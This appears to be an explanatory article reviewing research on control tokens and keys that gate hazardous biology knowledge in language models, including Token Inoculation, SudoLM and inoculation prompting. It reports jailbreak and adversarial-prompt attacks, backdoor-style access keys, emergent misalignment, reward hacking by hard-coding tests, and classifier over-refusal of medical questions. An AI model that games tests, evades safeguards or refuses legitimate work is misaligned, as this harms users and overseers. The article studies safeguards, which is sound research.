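# Binding hazardous knowledge to a control token in language models

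## What problem is a control token meant to solve?

A control token is a special item in a language model's vocabulary that developers insert into text to change the model's behavior. Most earlier work used such tokens to steer models away from toxic or otherwise unwanted text. A newer proposal uses one to control access to dangerous knowledge. The developer puts the token in front of risky passages during training, then teaches the model to answer risky questions when the token is present and refuse them when it is absent. By keeping the token out of public use, the developer controls when the model answers these questions.

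### Dual-use knowledge

Knowledge is dual-use when the same facts can serve good ends and bad ones. In virology, the usual example, someone designing a vaccine has to understand how a virus enters cells and escapes the immune system, and so does someone trying to make the virus more harmful. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives two more examples. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The paper adds that people with bad intentions exploit this ambiguity by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

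The wording of a question does little to help a developer decide whether a model should answer it. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) point out that hazardous and benign virology share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. To estimate the overlap roughly, they recorded a model's internal activity on hazardous biology questions and ordinary virology questions, then reduced the recordings to two dimensions. The region that held 90% of the hazardous questions also held 43% of the ordinary virology questions. Reducing 5,120 dimensions to two discards a lot of information, and the full space may separate the questions better. Still, a rule based on topic alone would make many mistakes.

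### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for whatever might come next. It works in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and gives each its number in that vocabulary. The model then looks up an embedding for each number, a long list of values that training can adjust, and passes the embeddings through its layers. Training changes the embeddings and all the other adjustable values (the weights, written $\theta$) so as to lower

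$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The sum is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that really did come next. Nothing in the formula separates a measles fact from a weapons fact. If predicting a passage takes knowledge of how a pathogen spreads, lowering the loss on that passage pushes the knowledge into the weights.

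A special token is a vocabulary entry that stands for no ordinary word. Chat models already use several, for instance to mark where a user's message begins. Each has its own number and embedding, so it differs from the characters a person would type to imitate it. Lee and colleagues call theirs the inoculation token, or [ino], and a tokenizer without that entry splits the typed version into five ordinary fragments. A new special token means nothing at first and acquires any meaning from the texts in which the developer places it.

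Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous corpus, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) describes as all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites. Continued pretraining applies the same objective to an existing model, using documents the developer has chosen. Developers call it midtraining when it falls between pretraining and the later stages. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Its simplest part is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example questions paired with the responses the developer wants. Roughly, pretraining supplies most of the knowledge and post-training determines what the model does with it, though either stage can do some of both.

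### Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering

Refusal training is the most common safeguard. The developer fine-tunes the model on dangerous requests paired with responses that decline them, and hopes that it generalises to requests it has not seen. As Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains, refusals and output screening guard against dangerous outputs without changing what the model stores. The usual complaint about refusal training is over-refusal. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the same generalisation that makes the method work, since a model that learns to decline from examples may decline too much. However, *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals on biological questions that covers 52 frontier models, reports that models can refuse more high-risk questions without refusing more biology questions in general.

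An extreme case of blocking too much comes from a different safeguard: classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect forbidden topics. Anthropic screens its Fable 5 model with them, and deliberately launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of a set of medical licensing questions and 99.4% of a set of rare-disease diagnoses. Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused almost none of either set. All three correctly answered 215 of the 258 licensing questions that Fable 5 did not answer correctly. Every refusal on the rare-disease set was blocked before Fable 5 had written anything. An update in August 2026 cut the biology blocks by about 85%. The results show how a safeguard that blocks far more than the dangerous material can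 prevent legitimate use, but they provide little evidence about refusal training itself.

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen body of knowledge but keeps the rest. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, should then fail to extract that knowledge. But unlearning can also damage knowledge of neighbouring subjects. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) unlearned hazardous biology from two models with a method they called CUT, an early form of what later work calls RMU. The model whose scores they broke down by subject kept its general college biology but lost its introductory virology, and they say that the method "unlearns too much".

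Data filtering acts earliest, by removing hazardous text before the model trains on it. Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the most robust defence for models whose weights anyone can download. But filtering depends on finding nearly all of the relevant text, and a developer who finds too little has to train again. Anthropic objects that filtering produces a model with "one fixed set of capabilities", so a company that wants one version that can discuss advanced virology and another that can't must train two models. Anthropic considers this prohibitively expensive at the frontier.

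### Keeping the knowledge behind a token

Lee and colleagues propose making the expression of hazardous knowledge conditional instead of making the knowledge less accessible to the model. Their method, Token Inoculation, leaves hazardous biology knowledge in the weights and trains the model to give hazardous answers only when [ino] is present. They also hope that keeping this knowledge will help the model identify more precisely which questions to refuse.

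Developers might want a switch mainly because some people who ask dangerous-looking questions have good reasons to ask. Li and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers serve an unlearned model to the public and the unrestricted one to approved users, such as virology researchers, whose identities have been checked. Companies now do something similar. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* allows selected institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas, and OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". In April 2026 the company released new life-sciences models only to selected enterprise customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic reserves its strongest model for biology research, Claude Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations. After its August update, Fable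 5 still passed virology, toxicology and molecular-design requests to a weaker model, which Anthropic admitted made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

A control token could let one set of weights serve both groups. The company's software would add the token to the model's input for a vetted laboratory and leave it out for everybody else. It isn't obvious that this is better than relaxing a classifier for the same laboratory, which can also be done for one customer and requires no retraining. The token has a clearer advantage over refusals trained into the weights, because a developer cannot lift those for one customer without a second version of the model. The advantage over filtering is clearer still. A rival design confines the knowledge to a removable part of the network. The token works as a control only if the company runs the model on its own machines, because anyone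 who holds the weights can insert the token themselves. Lee and colleagues exclude that case from the start.

### WMDP and MMLU

To judge any of these methods, researchers need to measure hazardous knowledge and related useful knowledge separately. They mostly use two multiple-choice tests.

Li and colleagues introduced WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The version in their paper has 4,157 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, including 1,520 in the biology part, WMDP-Bio; a later version has 3,668 in all. Publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, so the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. To check the proxy, the team also tested two models on 122 biology questions withheld because experts had judged them too sensitive to release. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions,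 before and after unlearning. Lower accuracy counts as safer. Li and colleagues explain that a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one that scores high may still be unable to put the facts together into a working plan.

MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, measures the general knowledge a model should keep, so higher scores are better. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Untrained people recruited online scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 90%. For hazardous biology, the virology subject serves as the adjacent domain, meaning benign knowledge close to the hazardous kind. The average over all subjects can hide damage there. When Li and colleagues unlearned hazardous material from Zephyr-7B, a small open model, WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from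 65.5% to 29.3% and overall MMLU only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but virology accuracy collapsed. Lee and colleagues used only 166 virology questions, so a score around 50% is uncertain by roughly eight percentage points either way. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces this uncertainty somewhat.

Both tests offer four options per question, so blind guessing earns 25% on average. That makes 25% the natural target for unlearning: a model that has truly lost the knowledge should land about there. A refusing model can go lower, depending on how the researcher scores it. Li and colleagues compare the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D and take the highest, which forces a choice and leaves no room for a refusal. Lee and colleagues let the model write a response, look for refusal phrases first, and count a refusal as earning no mark. If the model refuses a share $r$ of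 the questions and gets a share $a$ of the remainder right, its accuracy is

$$(1-r)\,a,$$

which tends to zero as refusals rise, however much the model knows. A WMDP-Bio score of 10% is therefore no sign of greater ignorance than a score of 25%. It usually means that the model declined.

### What a model knows, what it says, and what someone can get out of it

A language model can retain hazardous knowledge while revealing little of it by default. Lee and colleagues applied Token Inoculation to Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, and asked it the WMDP-Bio questions without the token. It refused 86.3% of them and answered 10.1% correctly, or about three quarters of those it did not refuse. With the token, it scored 80.4%, compared with 79.2% for the original model.

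A refusal that cites ignorance doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge either. *RefusalBench* (2026), which sorts responses to biological research prompts, has a separate category for refusals stating that the model *cannot* do a task, rather than that it should not.

How much an outsider can extract depends on how hard they try and what access they have. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of their unlearned models to see whether the right answers could still be recovered, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreak prompts on one biology and one cybersecurity question. The search jailbroke the original model in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. Yet they concede that someone who holds the weights can teach the model the same material again.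 Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it, and warn that current benchmarks often miss suppressed capabilities that fine-tuning or a jailbreak can bring back. A control token is designed to suppress knowledge that the developer deliberately leaves in the weights, so a low score without the token is reassuring only to the extent that outsiders cannot get the same answers some other way.

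## What did earlier experiments with tags and keys show?

Researchers were putting markers into training text well before anyone proposed using them to restrict access to hazardous biology. In 2019 Keskar and colleagues built CTRL, a language model trained on documents that each began with a control code, a token that stood for some property of the document. A user who put the same token at the start of a prompt got text with that property. Later researchers turned the codes into a safety measure by having the token stand for something the developer would rather the model did not write.

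### Good and bad tokens in pretraining

Language models learn to imitate their training text, including insults and leaked phone numbers. Deleting such text before training removes much that a model could have learned from, and large models are slow to forget text they have trained on. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for a way to let a model learn from undesirable text without imitating it.

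The method that worked best in their experiments is called conditional training. A program cuts each document into segments $x^1, \dots, x^n$, which are sentences in prose and lines in computer code. An automatic scorer gives each segment a reward $R(x^i)$, which is high when the segment is acceptable. If the reward reaches a threshold $t$, the program puts a "good" token in front of the segment, and otherwise a "bad" one. Writing $c^i$ for the token in front of segment $i$, training then maximises

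$$\log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to a text. This is just the ordinary next-token objective applied to text that happens to contain tags. It helps to split it into two parts:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \log \pi_\theta(c^i \mid \text{all earlier text}) + \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid c^i, \text{all earlier text}) \Big].$$

The left-hand term trains the model to predict from the preceding text whether the next sentence will be good or bad. The right-hand term trains it to predict the sentence once the tag is given, so it learns what sentences look like after a good token and after a bad one. To generate text, Korbak and colleagues put the good token at the start and sampled from there. For prose, they also set the probability of both tags to zero, which stops the model from generating a bad token and continuing with bad text.

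Tagging each sentence worked substantially better than tagging whole documents, the method Keskar and colleagues had used. Leaving a random 1% of sentences untagged made the model slightly better at ordinary text, probably because it had then trained on some untagged text.

The models were tiny by present standards, with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. In the main test, Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each finished model and averaged their toxicity scores from Detoxify, a classifier that estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. The model trained in the ordinary way scored 0.0141 and the one trained with tags scored 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. The tagged model's score was still falling when training ended. Detoxify both assigned the tags and graded the results, so part of the gain may come from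 avoiding whatever Detoxify detects.

They ran the same comparison for personal information and for badly formatted Python code, and tried four other training methods, including filtering. Filtering was best or second best at reducing the unwanted text on every task, and it beat the tags on Python formatting. But for personal information and for code, it reduced general ability more than any other method, measured by how closely the model's output distribution matched that of a much larger model. The tags reduced general ability only a little. In the toxicity experiment, the ordinary model averaged 72.1 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 71.4 for the tagged model and 71.0 for the filtered model. Differences of that size are within the noise. On a test of writing working programs, the filtered model did better than the tagged one.

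### Does the good token hold up against an adversary?

Unprompted samples show little about how a model responds to a user who is trying to provoke it. To simulate such a user, Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, write hostile prompts. They started with a pool of prompts and scored each by the average toxicity of the model's replies. They then picked four, favouring those with higher scores, showed them to InstructGPT as examples, and had it write twenty more for the pool. They repeated this for ten rounds and ran the whole procedure ten times per model.

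On toxicity and personal information, the tagged model's average score was up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's, even after all ten rounds. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the most effective prompt against the tagged model. However, scores rose from round to round for every method, with no clear plateau, and the attacker needed no access to the weights. The good token therefore made toxic text harder to elicit, but an outsider who kept trying could still get some. An attacker might need only a few successes if a token restricted access to the steps for making a pathogen more dangerous.

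### Tagging from the start or only at the end

Most developers would prefer to add tags late, since pretraining is the expensive part. To test this, Korbak and colleagues took models that had completed 50% or 90% of ordinary pretraining and trained them on tagged text for the remainder. Both did worse on toxicity and personal information than a model trained on tagged text throughout. The number of personal information items detected per character of text was 0.0013 with tagging from the start, 0.0018 with tagging in the second half and 0.0023 with tagging in the last tenth. The fully tagged model also took ten rounds of attack to reach a score that a late-tagged model reached after one.

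This comparison changes two things at once, so it doesn't prove that tags have to come early. The late-tagged models saw their tags later and also saw far fewer of them, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that the result depends closely on the *quantity* of feedback. The late-tagged models also had a technical handicap, because a partly trained model has no embedding for a new token. The researchers started the new embeddings at the average of the existing ones plus a little random noise, and still saw a notable drop in both safety and ability over the first 100 million tokens, about a third of the shorter run. On the other hand, even the shorter run spent a tenth of all training on tagged text, a much larger share than fine-tuning normally gets.

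### A harm tag inside unsafe text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied the idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters and changed how the tag works. They used two classifiers to score web text for safety from 0 (safe) to 5, and kept the higher score. They inserted a special token, meaning roughly "potentially unsafe content", only into text rated unsafe, at random positions amounting to 5% of the text's length. This gave better results than the 3% and 10% they also tried.

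The harm tag appears only in unsafe text, where it can occur at any position, so a model that has learned to predict it has in effect learned to detect harm. The model should give the tag a probability of around 5% in the middle of an unsafe passage and close to zero elsewhere. Maini and colleagues use this probability during generation, in a procedure they call Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search keeps several candidate continuations and extends the most probable ones. Safe Beam Search extends each candidate by its most probable next tokens, then checks the probability that the harm tag would come next. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability and keeps the most probable of the rest. This method steers with the left-hand term of the two-part formula above, whereas Korbak and colleagues steered with the right-hand term by fixing the tag and sampling the text.

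Maini and colleagues measured safety by attack success, the share of harmful requests the model complies with. After ordinary safety training, attack success was near zero for all their models. The models differed only after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. Attack success was then about 8% for the model whose tag was introduced in pretraining and about 30% for one whose tag was introduced only in fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that tags added late are brittle.

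The gap is large, but the tag was not the only thing that differed. The pretrained model had also read three sorts of specially written text: unsafe web pages rewritten with explanations of the risks, dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and lessons on why certain conduct is wrong. Maini and colleagues added these one at a time, and each step changed attack success after benign fine-tuning:

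| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same plus the harm tag | about 8% |

The model with tags only in fine-tuning had standard pretraining without these additions, so its fair starting point is probably the 38.8% of raw web text. The late tag lowered attack success by about nine percentage points from there, to about 30%. The early tag lowered it from 20.0% to about 8%, or twelve points. The early tag's proportional reduction was still much larger, at three fifths compared with less than a quarter. But the other data accounts for more of the gap between 8% and 30% than the timing of the tag does. Safe Beam Search may also have contributed, because the comparison does not separate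 the effect of having the tag in pretraining from the effect of searching with it.

Surprisingly, the model in the second row of the table, trained only on the safest text, complied with more harmful requests than the model trained on everything. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, though the difference is only five points and they did not test the explanation separately. Attack success on general lists of harmful requests also doesn't measure how much a model knows, because a model can comply with a request for help with a weapon and produce nonsense. The models in the table scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, so there was little expert knowledge of any kind to hide.

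### SudoLM: a secret key for chosen knowledge

*SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to restricting knowledge to users with a key. It divided what a model knows into public knowledge, open to everyone, and privileged knowledge, which the model should give only to users who hold the key. The paper's example is a question about prescription drugs, which a developer might want the model to answer for a doctor and decline for everyone else. The name comes from `sudo`, a command that gives a user administrator rights on some computers.

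The key is a string of ten tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary. An authorised user's software places it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. Liu and colleagues describe the key as a backdoor trigger, but they use it to control access. A backdoor is normally an attack in which someone secretly trains a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular string. The resulting model resembles the password-locked models that other researchers have built to study hidden capabilities.

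SudoLM leaves pretraining alone. The developer takes a finished model and trains it on pairs of responses to the same query, one preferred and one rejected:

| Query | Key in the prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Yes | Detailed answer | Refusal |
| Privileged | No | Refusal | Detailed answer |
| Public | No | Detailed answer | Refusal |

The training method is direct preference optimisation. For a query $x$ with key $\lambda$, it gives each response $y$ a score,

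$$s(y) = \log f_\theta(y \mid \lambda, x) - \log f_{\text{ref}}(y \mid \lambda, x),$$

and then compares the preferred response $y_w$ with the rejected response $y_l$ by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model made before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one more strongly than the copy does. Without the key, $\lambda$ drops out of the formula and the preferred response to a privileged query becomes the refusal.

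Liu and colleagues tried this on three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. In one test, the privileged knowledge was medicine, taken from about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors on an online forum. The Llama 3 model gave or withheld answers correctly 99.8% of the time. With the key, its medical answers scored 92.5 out of 100, compared with 91.8 for a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same material, so the lock did not make those answers worse. General ability fell slightly, with MMLU going from 65.2% to 63.9%.

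But this test was easy because the public questions were 1,000 queries that GPT-4 wrote to be unrelated to medicine. A model could pass by learning to recognise medical language, an approach that would not work for dual-use biology.

Their other test is harder in that respect. It uses TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Liu and colleagues first taught the models all the authors, then made a tenth of them privileged. Questions about privileged and public authors differ only in the name and the details. The Llama 3 model was right 94.75% of the time, compared with 90.9% for a model that ignores the key and answers everything. That baseline is high because only one test query in eleven calls for a refusal. The precision and recall reported for each model imply that the Llama 3 model answered about 11% of the 400 unauthorised questions, the smaller Llama 2 model 17% and the larger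 one 1%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the complete refusal that Liu and colleagues report elsewhere for the same task. If the calculation is right, the lock was noticeably less reliable when locked and open knowledge were similar, at least in two of the three models.

Liu and colleagues tested whether outsiders could guess SudoLM's key by trying ten wrong keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens). The models refused every privileged query. The researchers conclude that bypassing the control without the key is nearly impossible. This goes well beyond the evidence, because they tested only random strings, and an attacker would be more likely to rephrase the question, use a jailbreak or look for someone careless with the real key. A leaked key would be a serious problem because it consists of ordinary tokens that anyone can send. The inoculation token [ino] has an advantage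 here because typing its name does not produce the token.

### Inoculation prompting

Token Inoculation takes its name from inoculation prompting, a technique in which the marker is a plain sentence. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, developed it independently. Fine-tuning examples often teach a model an unwanted habit along with the wanted skill. The developer leaves the responses unchanged but adds to each training prompt an instruction that asks for the unwanted habit. When people later use the model without that instruction, it shows much less of the habit.

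In the clearest demonstration, a toy experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With no added instruction, the model learned to do both and did so on unrelated questions. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish in ordinary lower case.

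Their explanation is based on the training loss. A model instructed to speak Spanish already gives Spanish text a high probability, so the loss from the language is small and changes the weights little. Without the instruction, that loss is larger, and the easiest way to reduce it is for the model to speak Spanish everywhere. The measurements fit this account, although Tan and colleagues call for a more complete one.

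They then studied a more worrying side effect, emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as code with hidden security flaws, sometimes becomes malicious in general. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the general malice for three training sets, and the models still learned the narrow task.

In a control experiment, Tan and colleagues found that adding a meaningless trigger string did not prevent the misalignment. The instruction had to describe the behaviour. In a further experiment, they taught a small model that a persona called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals, then used "You are Bob" or "You are Alice" as the instruction. Bob worked about as well as a direct mention of Spanish, but Alice had a weaker effect than a direct mention of capitals. Earlier training can therefore make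 a marker work as an inoculation, though not reliably. A new special token would need some training of this kind before it could replace a descriptive sentence.

Wichers and colleagues looked at whether the wanted skill survives. In one of their four settings, they trained Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, on programming answers that all cheated by hard-coding the result of the one visible test. When the training prompts included an instruction to hard-code the result, the model learned to write more correct programs and cheated less than a model trained without the instruction. Two of the four instructions they tried left the model better than before training. The technique also helped in the other three settings, which involved flattery of users who are wrong, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and abusive replies on Reddit.

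They also found that instructions that bring out the bad behaviour most strongly before training tend to work best during it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where they could measure this. But the method is sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked against flattery, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Preliminary runs suggested that longer training weakens the protection. In two of six models, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when asked to.

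Tan and colleagues could bring out inoculated traits fairly easily with other prompts, and a one-line system prompt about code security was enough to revive the general misalignment. They suggest that the model learns to show the trait only when some contextual trigger is present, and for this reason they distinguish inoculation from unlearning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) later described inoculated models that gave misaligned answers 2% of the time with no system prompt but 13% of the time under some test prompts. Models without inoculation gave misaligned answers 11% of the time with no system prompt. This is a defect for a developer who wants to remove the trait, but one who wants to switch it on and off needs the model to tie it to a trigger in this way, and to only one trigger.

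Inoculation prompting seems to have moved quickly from research into commercial training. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has disclosed in its risk reports that it trained Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview this way. If so, at least one leading developer finds the technique practical at full scale. The same paper cites evidence that in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts, inoculation protects only partly against reward hacking, which means earning high scores without doing the task as intended. Inoculation is meant to keep unwanted *behaviour* out of the finished model, so its use in production is not evidence that a marker can hold back a body of facts.

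### From steering behaviour to locking knowledge

Toxicity is much easier to tag than dangerous knowledge. An insult is usually visible in the sentence that contains it, and a small classifier can find it. A hazardous fact may look like any other sentence in a virology paper, and a model might also infer it from several harmless sentences that nobody had reason to mark. Missing some insults makes the model a little ruder, but if the tagger misses the one sentence that states a dangerous step, the model may learn that step with no marker attached.

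The experiments with pretraining tags also didn't test whether a model could give good answers when the tag was used to release knowledge. Korbak and colleagues blocked their bad token after training, and Maini and colleagues steered away from theirs. A vetted virologist, however, needs accurate and complete answers. SudoLM's developers did check the answers behind its key, and they held up, but the key was added after the model had already learned the medical knowledge from ordinary, unmarked text. None of these experiments marked hazardous knowledge while the model was first learning it and then taught the model to release that knowledge in response to the same mark.

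## How is hazardous knowledge tied to a token, step by step?

Token Inoculation uses the same token to mark hazardous text and to release hazardous answers. However, Lee and colleagues start from finished chat models, which had already learned the biology from unmarked text.

The procedure has four steps. First, a scoring rule picks out the sentences to mark. The model then trains on documents in which the token [ino] comes before each of those sentences. During fine-tuning, it learns to answer hazardous questions after the token and to refuse them without it. Finally, the developer serves the model, normally without the token. The main version covers biology, uses multiple-choice questions and runs on Qwen2.5-14B.

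### The hazard axis

Lee and colleagues use a hazard score to measure how closely a sentence resembles hazardous text, because experts would take far too long to mark the dangerous sentences in thousands of papers by hand. They apply the score to WMDP's forget corpus, which accompanies the benchmark for use in unlearning experiments. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the biology part of the corpus as the research papers from which the benchmark's developers generated the WMDP-Bio questions.

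Lee and colleagues first search this corpus with two lists of keywords. One has 20 patterns related to laboratory manipulation, mostly common genetic engineering terms, plus a few that refer explicitly to weapons or dangerous pathogens. The other has 13 patterns from clinical medicine and epidemiology, such as words for patients, symptoms and statistical methods. They discard sentences that match both lists and sample 1,000 sentences from each group.

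A small embedding model then turns each sampled sentence $s$ into a vector $e(s)$, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Call the average vector of the laboratory sentences $\mu_L$ and that of the clinical sentences $\mu_C$. The hazard axis is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

$$a = \frac{\mu_L - \mu_C}{\lVert \mu_L - \mu_C \rVert}.$$

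It points from typical clinical text towards typical laboratory text. The hazard score of any sentence is the cosine similarity between its vector and this axis,

$$h(s) = \frac{e(s) \cdot a}{\lVert e(s) \rVert},$$

which lies between −1 and 1. Substituting the first formula into the second makes the score easier to interpret:

$$h(s) = \frac{e(s)\cdot\mu_L - e(s)\cdot\mu_C}{\lVert e(s)\rVert \, \lVert \mu_L - \mu_C\rVert}.$$

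The numerator compares the sentence with the average laboratory sentence and with the average clinical one. If it resembles both equally, it scores zero.

Lee and colleagues mark a sentence if its cosine score is above 0.15. The threshold can be this low because the subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with the laboratory average at (0.8, 0.6) and the clinical average at (0.6, 0.8). A sentence exactly at the laboratory average would score 0.14, just below the threshold. They chose 0.15 to match the hazard level of the questions they use later in fine-tuning, and it marks 40.5% of the sentences in the biology forget corpus.

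### A marked article about Epstein-Barr virus

The paper illustrates the rule with one complete document, a short introduction to inherited immune disorders that make Epstein-Barr virus infection dangerous. Cohen and Meyts (2020), in *EBV Infection and Human Primary Immune Deficiencies*, explain that the virus infects nearly 95% of people and that most never become ill from it, but that it can kill people with defective immune systems.

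The rule puts [ino] in front of 7 of the document's 18 sentences (39%), close to the share for the whole corpus. One marked sentence says that the virus usually stays latent in B cells (the white blood cells that make antibodies) and produces very few of its proteins there. Another says that natural killer cells and several types of T cell keep infected cells under control. A third says that finding the mutations behind severe infections helps researchers identify proteins that immune cells use to interact with each other.

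These three sentences describe ordinary immunology. *Co-Stimulatory Molecules during Immune Control of Epstein Barr Virus Infection*, a review article, lists almost the same immune cells when it describes how the body controls the virus. None of the three sentences seems likely to help someone build a weapon. They probably score highly because sentences about cells, proteins and mutations resemble laboratory text more than text about patients, even when they don't describe anyone manipulating anything.

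An earlier version of the paper has an example that suits the method better, from an article on treating multiple sclerosis. Shortened and paraphrased, the marked passage reads:

> Patients with multiple sclerosis have fewer T cells that react to their own infected B cells. [ino] AdE1-LMPpoly is a new engineered adenovirus carrying pieces of three Epstein-Barr proteins. Patients with a cancer of the nose and throat live longer when treated with T cells grown with it.

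Here the rule marks the sentence about an engineered virus but not the clinical sentences. WMDP classifies viral vector engineering as dual-use, so the mark is defensible, although this vector is part of an experimental treatment. When Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.05, the rule also marked the article's disclosure that two researchers held a patent.

### What does the score detect?

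The score detects whether a sentence reads more like laboratory research than clinical medicine. This is somewhat related to danger, because a person trying to make a pathogen more harmful would need laboratory methods. But Lee and colleagues describe the first keyword list as standard terms in experimental molecular biology. Such terms are far more common in research papers than terms for weapons, so they presumably dominate the 1,000 sentences that determine $\mu_L$.

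The score probably errs in both directions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects similarity of topic and method "rather than actual risk", and that it may mark a treatment protocol that uses similar techniques. They say less about the risk of leaving hazardous text unmarked, which matters more for safety. WMDP-Bio covers past biological attacks, and an account of an attack may well read like an outbreak report, full of cases and deaths. The axis would place such a sentence closer to the clinical end, so it would go into training unmarked.

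The rule also scores each sentence alone. In the Epstein-Barr document, one of the sentences marked at the 0.05 threshold is "This indicates a unique characteristic of EBV relative to other pathogens." A reader can't tell from that sentence what "this" refers to. A dangerous instruction spread over three bland sentences would likewise be hard to recognize from any one of them.

Much of the selection happens before scoring. Lee and colleagues score only papers that WMDP's developers had already linked to hazardous questions, so a laboratory sentence in these papers is more likely to contain hazardous knowledge than one from biology at large. A developer marking a whole pretraining corpus would not start with preselected papers. If they applied the same score to every biology paper on the web, they would probably mark many harmless sentences about making insulin or studying fruit flies.

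The collection also doesn't contain everything the benchmark tests. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning, searched the forget corpora for keywords from the correct answers and found them for 92.9% of the 1,273 questions in the current WMDP-Bio. That is a rough upper limit on coverage, since a paper can contain a keyword without the fact that the question asks for. Hazardous biology that is missing from the corpus is never marked.

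Lee and colleagues suggest that having a language model judge each sentence would make the marking more precise, but they think this would take too much compute for an entire pretraining corpus. It would have been feasible for the few thousand documents in their own experiment, and a comparison would have shown how much worse the crude score is.

### Continued pretraining on marked text

In the second step, the model trains on 5,000 documents from the biology forget corpus, with the marks in place, mixed with 10,000 general documents from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The general documents help the model keep its broader knowledge while it trains on the virology material.

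The mixture has no separate supply of harmless biology. WMDP does offer a set of general biology papers, which its developers filtered by keyword to remove topics related to the questions, but this set is hard to distinguish from the hazardous papers. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) measured an average overlap between the two of 20.8% in single words and 5.5% in word pairs, and its unlearning method had almost no effect when it used the harmless papers as the text to preserve. With WikiText as the only separate harmless text, nearly all the unmarked biology that the model reads at this stage comes from the 59.5% of sentences in the hazardous papers that fell below the threshold. The model therefore has to learn what [ino] means mainly from contrasts within the same papers.

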